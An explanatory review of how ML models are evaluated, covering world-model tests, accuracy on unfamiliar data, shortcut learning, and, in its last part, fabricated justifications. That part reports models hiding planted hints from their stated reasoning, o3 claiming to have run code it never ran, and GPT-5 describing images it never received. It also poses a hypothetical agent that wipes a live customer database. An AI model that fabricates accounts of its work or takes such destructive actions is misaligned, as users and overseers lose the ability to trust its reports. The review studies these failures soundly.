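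The control rules out a correct map with random slips. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model's map was incoherent, but a model could also have a correct map and make systematic mistakes in using it. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the evidence strongly favours an incoherent map over a correct map with random slips, but that comparison omits the third hypothesis of systematic mistakes.

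### Othello and seating puzzles

The same tests distinguished two models trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. Without interference, both completed every game legally, but the championship model's compression score was 0.00 and the synthetic model's was 0.98. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 66% of games without an illegal move and the synthetic model 99%. With 10% of moves replaced, the figures were 5% and 97%.

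In both Othello and the taxi study, the robust model had learned from random or synthetic data and the fragile ones from purposeful play or driving. Championship players rarely reach the odd positions that random moves create, and drivers on the shortest path rarely end up facing the wrong way. The variety of the training data would have predicted these results about as well as compression did. However, a deployer who buys a model usually can't inspect its training data but can test the model.

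The researchers also gave seating puzzles to eight general-purpose language models. Three people sit in three seats, and clues such as "person A is in seat 1" narrow down the arrangements. When the clues left only one possible arrangement, GPT-4 solved every puzzle and Llama-3 8B solved 85%. To test compression, the researchers gave the models two differently worded sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked them to judge whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 scored 0.21, barely above Llama-3 8B's 0.18. Qwen 1.5 110B had the highest score, 0.53.

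A typical error was to call a statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set, an inconsistency that couldn't be seen in GPT-4's perfect score on the complete puzzles. But these puzzles had no equivalent of the detour test, so they don't show whether the models with low compression failed more often at anything else.

### Planetary orbits

Adapting a model to a new task can also expose it to unfamiliar conditions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were extremely accurate, with an error 100 steps ahead about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planets don't move.

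The simulated planets obeyed Newton's laws, under which a planet's future depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at that moment. Together, these make up the planet's state. The researchers' inductive bias probe measures whether a model relies on this state when it learns something new:

1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
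2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
3. Record the copy's predictions for examples it has not seen.
4. Repeat with 100 different quantities, and check whether the copies make similar predictions for similar states and different predictions for different ones.

The orbit model did poorly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

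Another experiment used Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A simple method with direct access to the true state recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

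These failures occurred on tasks that the model had not originally learned, and its accuracy on orbits did not predict them. Vafa and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that models with better probe scores should do better after fine-tuning. They tested ten networks on three new Othello tasks, such as judging which colour has more pieces on the board. Five of the networks had already learned to play legal moves, and five had no prior training.

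In the scores published by Vafa and colleagues, networks with better probe scores tended to be less accurate on all three tasks. The paper reports correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 but omits their signs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are negative, from about −0.48 to −0.96. One untrained network with an extreme probe score accounts for much of this, but the correlations among the five pre-trained networks alone are still roughly −0.6 to −0.7. The probe found a real weakness in the orbit model, but these results give no reason to use its scores to rank models.

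The researchers also fine-tuned an Othello model to draw the current board. The boards it drew were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real board. The model had apparently kept little more information than it needed to choose a legal move, which would explain how a model can score above 99% on legal moves without tracking the whole board.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found three reasons the orbit model had missed Newton's law. One was how the model represented position. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after 20 billion tokens of training data (the basic units a model reads, here coordinates), its internal layout of the bins matched their true positions only roughly. In that layout, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without reliable positions,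 a model can't calculate distances or the force that depends on them.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers solves this, but small errors then build up as the model uses its own predictions as inputs, and the predicted planets fly off or fall into the sun. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

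The models still did not learn Newton's law, because they were given too many past positions. With 100 past positions, a model's internal activity closely matched the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's older description of orbits. With only the last two, it closely matched the gravitational force instead. Two positions are enough to estimate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all the information required to apply Newton's law.

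The models with a longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. A model could therefore fail to find Newton's law and still do its main task well, and one that produces a nonsensical force formula may still have learned something general about orbits. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Newtonian model would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. They also used newly trained models and a simpler dataset for the experiment on history, so it remains unknown whether the original model had learned Kepler's ellipses.

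### Inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas returned to the taxi study and looked for a map inside the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal activity over many routes that passed through it. They then tried to locate the taxi on new routes by finding the average closest to the model's current activity. For 99.6% of intersections, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time.

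The network's activity also contained information about the streets. A simple readout of that activity predicted which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections the researchers hadn't used to build the readout.

A network may not use information that researchers can read out of it. To test whether the model used the taxi's position, Beckmann and colleagues edited that position in the model's activity. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn away from the destination but required different turns. When the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern of activity and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next turn was the one that would have been right at the other intersection. This never happened without the edit, and it happened in 8% of cases when the researchers added a random intersection's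 pattern instead.

So the model had an accurate map and used it. Most of its errors came from misidentifying its position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap inside the network, and when the pattern for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can mask it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but illegal at its true position.

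Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. A model that confuses two such intersections still makes a legal turn, and can often recover its position from its recent turns. This is another reason why a near-perfect rate of legal turns is not very informative, since it doesn't show when the model lost its place but still made a legal turn.

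The position signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the situations in ordinary routes like those in the training data. In routes between random pairs of intersections, they made up 5.4% of the situations and accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. The random pairs were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training.

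Beckmann and colleagues studied detours that forced the model to take the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. Individual forced turns did not noticeably disturb the position signal. But they nearly always led away from the destination, so after many of them the taxi had travelled a long way and still had far to go.

The low compression score has a similar explanation. The errors arose during the long continuations that followed the two routes. Vafa and colleagues had read the score as a failure to recognise that two routes led to the same place, but in all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had the correct intersection at the end of both routes.

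To confirm this, the researchers kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination further away in seven steps. Compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, while illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Across the seven distances, the correlation between compression and the rate of illegal turns was −0.957.

This correlation comes from seven averages within a single model, so it doesn't show that compression can rank different models. For this model, compression was mostly an indirect measure of the error rate on long, difficult routes, rather than of the state of the map, as intended. Comparing it with the success rate is therefore more a comparison of success in hard and easy conditions than of what the failures contain and how often they occur.

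A good compression score can also be meaningless, so an evaluator needs the success rate to interpret it. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller taxi model through its training, and very early on it scored 0.40 for compression although only 1.8% of its routes were free of illegal turns. A model can accept the same continuations after two routes because it is wrong about both in the same way.

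The researchers then tried to repair the model by adding the pattern for the taxi's true position to the network's activity after every turn. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the bad routes. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. But success under detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so about three-quarters of those failures remained. Some of the remaining failures had no illegal turn but ended in the wrong place. Losing track of the taxi's position is thus a well-supported explanation for the model's illegal turns, but only a partial one for its failures under detours.

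The original diagnosis may have been right for the two other taxi models. The same method located the taxi reliably at only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the traffic model. Readouts of where a turn would lead were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. The evidence about position is mixed, because a different kind of readout could locate the taxi in the shortest-path model about 92% of the time. But neither model seems to contain a usable record of how the streets connect.

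### Choosing a remedy

The taxi models' errors correctly indicated that the models were fragile. The random-walk model may have had a wrong map or been losing track of its location. The difference matters to the developer who has to fix the model, but either problem was a good reason to hesitate before using it in a city full of roadworks.

The shortest-path model seems to lack a map. Telling such a model where it is won't help much, and it probably needs to learn from more varied routes. For a model that has a map but loses its place, Beckmann and colleagues suggest practice on long journeys that end far from where they began. A developer could also use a satellite receiver to find the current intersection and restart the model from there every 20 turns or so. That might be much cheaper than retraining, though none of these studies tried it.

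Results from the smaller taxi models fit this view. Vafa and colleagues had trained on the random walks for one pass through the data. Teoh and colleagues used six, and even their standard model handled detours better. Beckmann and colleagues examined two of these smaller models and found that their internal maps were about as good as the larger model's. But the smaller models lost their position less often, at 0.56% of steps for the standard model and 0.24% for NextLat, compared with 1.52% for the larger one.

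The orbit model needed different changes. Liu and colleagues found that once the training set was large, using fewer bins for the coordinates helped much more than adding data, and that a model represented forces only when it was given less history. A developer who took the nonsensical formulas as a sign of too little training would have spent money on more training instead of making these changes.

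An evaluator could make the same mistake with an agent such as D, which wiped a customer database after some records failed a validation check. The evaluator might conclude that D takes shortcuts and retrain it to respect checks. But D might have understood the rules and, late in a long session, lost track of which database it was connected to. In that case the retraining would do little, and naming the live database in every prompt might prevent the next loss. The evaluator could test this by running the task early and late in a session, with and without the database named in the prompt, and counting how often D wipes the database under each condition.

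## Whether test accuracy carries over to unfamiliar conditions

The taxi and Othello experiments each compared only a few models, so chance could have produced a misleading ranking. The best evidence in favour of success rates comes from a much larger comparison. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "frog" or "truck". They tested the models on new pictures from the same source as the training data, then on pictures from a different source, such as another photograph collection, satellite images from later years or pictures with artificial fog.

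They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on unfamiliar data on the vertical axis. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once the researchers had changed the scale. Each axis showed the probit of the accuracy, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The probit is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% takes up about eleven times as much room as the step from 50% to 51%. The line has the form:

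probit(unfamiliar accuracy) = a × probit(familiar accuracy) + b

If a is 0.7 and b is 0, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data will score about 82%, 88% and 95% on unfamiliar data, so all three do worse but their ranking stays the same.

The table shows how well a line fitted the results of some of the tests. R² measures what share of the variation in accuracy under unfamiliar conditions the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

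| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | A newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
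| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Training a network for longer or on more pictures only moved it along the line. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a similar result for ImageNot, a dataset designed as an alternative to ImageNet. Six well-known learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers retrained them on ImageNot.

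Where the line holds, the model with the best test score is also the best model for the new conditions. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for several of these shifts, the line predicts accuracy to within one percentage point. That is precise enough to rank most models but less useful for estimating rare failures. If the line predicts 95% accuracy, a one-point error is a fifth of the predicted failures.

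### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' results is Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals. Models classified each image by whether it contained a tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and this reduced some models' accuracy much more than others'. The spread remained when the researchers averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs.

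Random noise was another exception. When the researchers added the same amount of independent noise to every part of the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

A theorem by Miller and colleagues helps to explain when a line should appear. Each example is a list of d numbers. The examples in two categories cluster around opposite points, μ and −μ, with random scatter of size σ. The shift multiplies μ by α and the scatter by γ, then moves μ a distance β in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained before the shift, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

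|probit(unfamiliar accuracy) − (α/γ) × probit(familiar accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ)/d)

The ratio α/γ is the same for every classifier, so it sets the slope of a common line. The right-hand side limits how far a classifier can be from that line, and this limit shrinks as d grows. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the classifier's direction, so the move hardly affects the classifier.

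The theorem requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. It can also disappear without an adversary if the models rely on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. A change that removes the shortcut then exposes the models' weakness, much as forced detours did in the taxi experiment.

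*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

### One hundred models with the same score

Across a wide range of models, accuracy in unfamiliar conditions can closely follow a linear trend with test accuracy, even if that trend is little help in comparing two models with nearly equal test scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, studied models with nearly equal scores. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which chooses the answer.

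On 9,815 ordinary test pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut works for many ordinary pairs, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swapped subject and object in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

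The copies' ordinary test scores were too close together to identify the fragile ones. The content of their failures gave a partial warning. All 100 copies gave the wrong answer on the same 526 ordinary pairs, and in some of these the two sentences shared many words but the first did not imply the second. In one pair, a man leaves his horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the second sentence swaps the horses. A careful reader might have suspected from such pairs that the copies were using the word-overlap shortcut. But every copy failed on these pairs, so they didn't distinguish the copies that would score near zero on HANS from the rest. The pairs on which the copies disagreed would have been more useful for that. On average, two copies gave different labels to 6.9% of the test, or about 680 pairs.

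Ordinary tests may also contain few failures of this kind. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) looked at ordinary test pairs in which more than 80% of the second sentence's words also appeared in the first, but the first did not imply the second. Models trained on the same data as the BERT copies got 93.6% of these right, compared with 56.2% of similar pairs from HANS. The HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive voice, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the gap. Blaming all the HANS failures on word overlap might therefore exaggerate how much the models rely on that shortcut.

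The BERT results are now mainly of historical interest. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that larger models and longer training improved performance on pairs with many shared words. The general problem is older and wider than BERT. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), call it underspecification, meaning that a training process can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. Developers can't use test scores to choose between such models.

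### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a case reported in 2019 in which researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. The model had learned to use the tube as a clue, so it could miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

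A made-up example shows how the same shortcut can produce both patterns. Suppose one model uses only the appearance of the lung and detects 85% of collapsed lungs, whether or not the patient has a tube. A second model also uses the presence of a tube, and detects 98% of cases with a tube but only 40% of cases without one. The table shows the share of collapsed lungs that each model detects in three places, and excludes false alarms.

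| Where the images come from | Cases with a tube | Lung model | Tube model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 85% | 92% |
| Second hospital | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| Emergency department, before treatment | 0% | 85% | 40% |

The tube model scores higher on both the original test and at the second hospital, so comparing only those two places would suggest that accuracy carries over. It scores lower only when fewer than about 78% of cases have a tube. In general, accuracy on familiar data remains a good guide while a shortcut still works in most new cases, but becomes a bad one when the shortcut disappears or points to the wrong answer.

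In this example, the failures do give advance warning. Only 100 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the original test have no tube, but they account for 60 of the tube model's 78 misses. The lung model misses 150 cases, of which only 15 have no tube. An evaluator who sorted the misses by whether a tube was present would have good reason to reject the tube model for use in an emergency department, despite its higher score.

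The evaluator would have to think of checking for tubes, and would have to check the successes as well as the misses. Without knowing how many of the 1,000 patients had tubes, the evaluator couldn't tell whether 60 misses without a tube were unusual.

### Results hidden in the average

Some researchers suspect that the line depends heavily on which tests are used. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that harmful shortcuts still work in most popular benchmarks of unfamiliar conditions, so these benchmarks don't test whether models rely on them. The second hospital in the example above would be such a benchmark. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the shortcut's relationship to the right answer in a suitable test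 must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. Such tests do not show a strong positive correlation between accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for shortcuts inside existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each one got right. They then used a method called OODSelect to search for a large group of unfamiliar examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar examples do worse. They used some models for the search and others to check the result.

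Across models, accuracy on familiar chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system. Within a group of 55,000 of the unfamiliar X-rays, 77% of the set, the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area. To do better on average, they must have gained more than three times as much per image on the other 23% as they lost on the 77%. In other datasets, the affected groups made up about half of a set of online comments that models had to label as toxic or not, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

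The pattern in this group of examples also held for models that were not used in the search, which suggests that it was not a chance result of searching tens of thousands of examples. It was weaker, but still present, when these models had different architectures from the ones used in the search. Random groups of examples still showed the strong positive correlation.

In an interview with Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best model on average could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the new data. This is a stronger claim than a correlation of −0.60 supports. The correlation shows that better models tend to do worse on that group, but not that the best model does worst.

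These results are a reason to look more closely at which cases fail, but reading the most obvious failures may not help. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. Many of these examples are hard for every model or have wrong labels, whereas a shortcut shows up in cases that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong. Some shortcuts may also be invisible to a human reader. Salaudeen and colleagues cite research in which AI systems could tell a patient's race from X-rays using features that people have not yet been able to see.

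OODSelect cannot give a warning before deployment either, because it needs the correct answers for the new data and the results of many models on that data. By the time a deployer has these, they have already run the shift test.

There is a reasonable case for trusting average accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge a view they attribute to Wenzel and colleagues (2022), that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the new data as a whole. They reply that a model can keep a good average by using such a correlation and still harm the people for whom it is false. A deployer who cares about the total number of errors may do well to rely on test accuracy, but one who must avoid missing a particular group of patients needs results for that group. A benchmark chosen because test accuracy doesn't carry over to it can't show how often this happens in real deployments.

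*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for estimating accuracy on unlabeled new data also failed under the same kind of shift, where subgroups carried strong shortcuts. When the researchers applied five of the methods to each category of a dataset separately, without such shortcuts, average rank correlations between estimated and actual accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.79.

A large drop in performance doesn't always mean that a model used a shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested simple fake-news classifiers on unfamiliar topics. The best one's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. But the share of articles in the category it had to detect had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. Restoring the original balance raised F1 to 0.94, so the change in balance accounted for about three-quarters of the loss.

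The classifier still found 95% of the articles it was meant to find, down from 99%, but the share of its selections that were correct fell from 99% to 70%. This pattern suggests that the decision threshold was too low for the new mix of articles, and adjusting a threshold takes much less work than retraining a model. The content of the failures revealed this likely cause, but the failures appeared only once the classifier was tested on new topics.

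### Newer models

Success rates remain useful for language models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared ways to predict how well models handle computer code, which served as unfamiliar text. Loss on familiar text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, predicted this better than measures of how the model arranges words and text internally. An ordinary score can therefore be more predictive than an elaborate measurement, though this study did not examine the content of failures.

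The models in Salaudeen and colleagues' main experiments were all trained on the familiar datasets. The researchers also tested vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, without training them on those datasets. Even on the groups found by OODSelect, the vision-language models that were more accurate on familiar pictures tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the models avoid shortcuts, because both sets of pictures may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

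Tests of leading models in 2025 found shortcuts that ordinary scores had not revealed. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying medical image, then removed the images. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 66.3% with the images and 20% expected from guessing. It may have remembered some published answers or recognised which answers tend to go with which questions.

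An evaluator who read only GPT-5's failures could have missed this problem, because the evidence is in answers the grader marked correct. The failures were more informative for GPT-4o, which scored just 3.4% without images because it often declined to answer. That was the lowest score of any model on this test, but declining is far safer for a patient than guessing confidently about a missing image.

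In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. GPT-5 still scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. The new images may have been harder to interpret, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

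Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, offer more direct evidence that reading failures can predict new ones. They worked from a model's ordinary errors to a test of suspected shortcuts:

1. They collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911.
2. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possible results of a shortcut, and human reviewers accepted 194. In a typical case, a model might decide that it is raining because someone in a sunny picture is holding an umbrella.
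3. For each suspected shortcut, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

Fifteen models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions, but only 23% to 51% on the generated pictures with misleading features. Guessing would have given about 41%. The researchers had chosen the cases using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max, so the low scores for those three are partly due to that selection. The other twelve models also did much worse on these pictures, so one model's errors helped predict where others would fail.

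Human reviewers confirmed a shortcut in fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's errors, and about a third of those cases failed the test with generated pictures.

Models that were more accurate on ordinary questions still tended to be more accurate on the generated pictures. The correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.79 across the 15 models. On the 124 original pictures it is only about 0.35, leaving out GPT-4o, whose errors supplied those pictures. This lower figure is uncertain because there are so few models and pictures. Accuracy on ordinary questions also did not indicate that most models would do worse than guessing on some of the generated pictures.

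Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures with misleading features, which raised its accuracy on shortcuts it had not seen in that training from 35% to 78%. However, its overall performance fell by 14%, apparently because the shortcuts had been helping it answer ordinary questions. A developer who compared the two versions by their ordinary success rates would have kept the original, which was more easily misled by shortcuts.

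Two other models, Llama-3.2-11B and GPT-4o mini, scored 73.1% and 73.6% on the ordinary questions, but 42.6% and 23.4% on the generated pictures with misleading features. GPT-4o mini may have done worse partly because it shares shortcuts with GPT-4o, which supplied the errors. To test whether failure content predicts a gap that accuracy does not, evaluators could read both models' ordinary errors without seeing the later results and predict which model would do worse on the generated pictures.

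Researchers could repeat this with models whose ordinary scores differ by using a method from *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025). The paper uses accuracy on familiar data to predict accuracy on each unfamiliar test, then studies the differences between predicted and actual accuracy. If evaluators' notes on ordinary failures predicted those differences, the notes would contain information about fragility that the success rate lacks.

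## Fabricated justifications as a warning sign

Evaluators who record a model's failures often rely on the model's own explanation of what it did, which may be false. A fabricated justification is a stated reason, source or action that was invented or did not produce the answer. Some researchers treat fabrication as a warning sign even when the answer is right.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug. It may give a false account of how it found the fix, claiming to have worked it out from the error message when it copied it from a comment in the code. It may invent an action, claiming to have run the tests when it ran none. Or it may describe its work truthfully, but the fix works only because two of its mistakes cancel out. In that case, its steps don't support its answer, and its next fix may fail.

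### Hints that models leave out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the standard way to catch false explanations that models give for their answers. In one version, the researchers showed models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for the next question too. They wrote plausible reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

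Later versions usually plant a hint in the question itself:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. A second language model usually does this, because a search for keywords can't tell whether the hint played any part in the reasoning.

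The admission rate is the share of these switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Newer results are higher but vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Differences in the hints, questions, judge or model version may explain the gap.

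The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured admission rates. With a Claude Sonnet model as judge, GPT-OSS-120B admitted the hint in 84.9% of cases and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think in 81.0%. With a two-stage procedure, the figures were 94.7% and 71.9%. A deployer would think the two models about equally candid from the first pair of figures and very different from the second, so comparing admission rates from different studies is unwise.

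An explanation that omits a hint isn't always fabricated either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues this from experiments with small Llama and Gemma models. An explanation can leave out one cause and still be accurate about the others. For example, a student who glimpses a classmate's answer may go on to solve the problem properly. The written solution then describes real work, although it omits the glimpse.

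Some switches also happen by chance, since models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 80 of them don't mention the hint. If 20 of the 200 would have switched without the hint, up to a quarter of the 80 apparent fabrications are honest.

### Actions that never happened

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce described its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This version had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run it. In one conversation, it wrote that it had done the calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number and wrote that a program had confirmed it was prime. The number was not prime, and when the user objected, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. Someone who needed a prime for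 an encryption key could have ended up with a weak key and a false assurance that it was sound.

These conversations show what o3 could do, but not how often it did so in ordinary use, because Transluce was looking for such behaviour. They also don't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. On another occasion, o3 claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read documents that it had read in 36 seconds, and a deceptive model would have no obvious reason to say this. A simpler explanation is that people often write that they ran a program or spent a weekend reading, and a model trained on their writing produces similar sentences even when they aren't true. If so, the inventions are poor evidence of hidden goals, but they are still good evidence that o3's reports about its own work are unreliable.

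A model's success rate can rise even as it fabricates more. OpenAI found that o3 tended to make more claims than the earlier model o1 when answering factual questions, which increased the number of both accurate and false claims. A benchmark that counts only right answers would show the improvement but not the extra false claims.

It is easier to confirm that a model invented an action than that it gave a false account of its reasoning. If a model claims to have run a test, a complete log shows whether it did, but nobody can look up why it chose one option over another.

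### Findings from missing images

As described earlier, GPT-5 answered some medical questions correctly with the images removed. Gu and colleagues read a sample of models' explanations and found correct answers accompanied by descriptions of features that weren't in the image, or of an image the model had never received. In other cases, a model first misread a real image and then reasoned carefully from the mistake.

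Without the images, GPT-5 apparently got its answers partly from associations between the question and the usual set of options, not from its descriptions of the image. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. With the images present, GPT-5's accuracy did rise, from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without them, it fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of guessing.

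Letting models answer that they didn't know didn't help much. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy without images rose to 42.9%. If it had used the option to admit that it couldn't see the image, its accuracy should have fallen. Gu and colleagues conclude that models treated "Unknown" as one more wrong answer to eliminate.

The study is weaker evidence of how common fabricated explanations are. Gu and colleagues say that models often gave false justifications, but they don't give a rate. Some of their examples came from asking GPT-5 for its reasons after it had answered, and the prompts told the model to reply only with one of the options, which would make it hard for a model that follows instructions to decline.

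An invented finding can also accompany a well-founded answer. On 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86.6% to 82.9%, probably because the text alone was enough to answer many of them. On 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, removing the images lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6%. A doctor reading an invented image description would have reason to distrust the model on either set, but the answer would be more likely to be right on the *JAMA* questions.

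### Right answers from unsound steps

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, looked for unsound steps inside a model instead of in its written reasoning. They gave 500 school-level word problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and recorded the activity in each layer of the network. Their score combined three measurements:

- how similar the activity was when the model did the same problem twice
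- whether the number of sharp changes between layers matched the number of steps the problem required
- whether the model used an appropriate share of its layers.

The model got 61% of the problems right. Sahoo and colleagues classed 56 of its 305 correct answers as products of stable reasoning and the other 249 (81.6%) as inconsistent.

The labels did not pick out the unreliable answers. About 100 of the 500 answers passed the test for stable reasoning, and 44 of these were wrong. "Stable" answers were right about 56% of the time, compared with about 62% for "inconsistent" ones.

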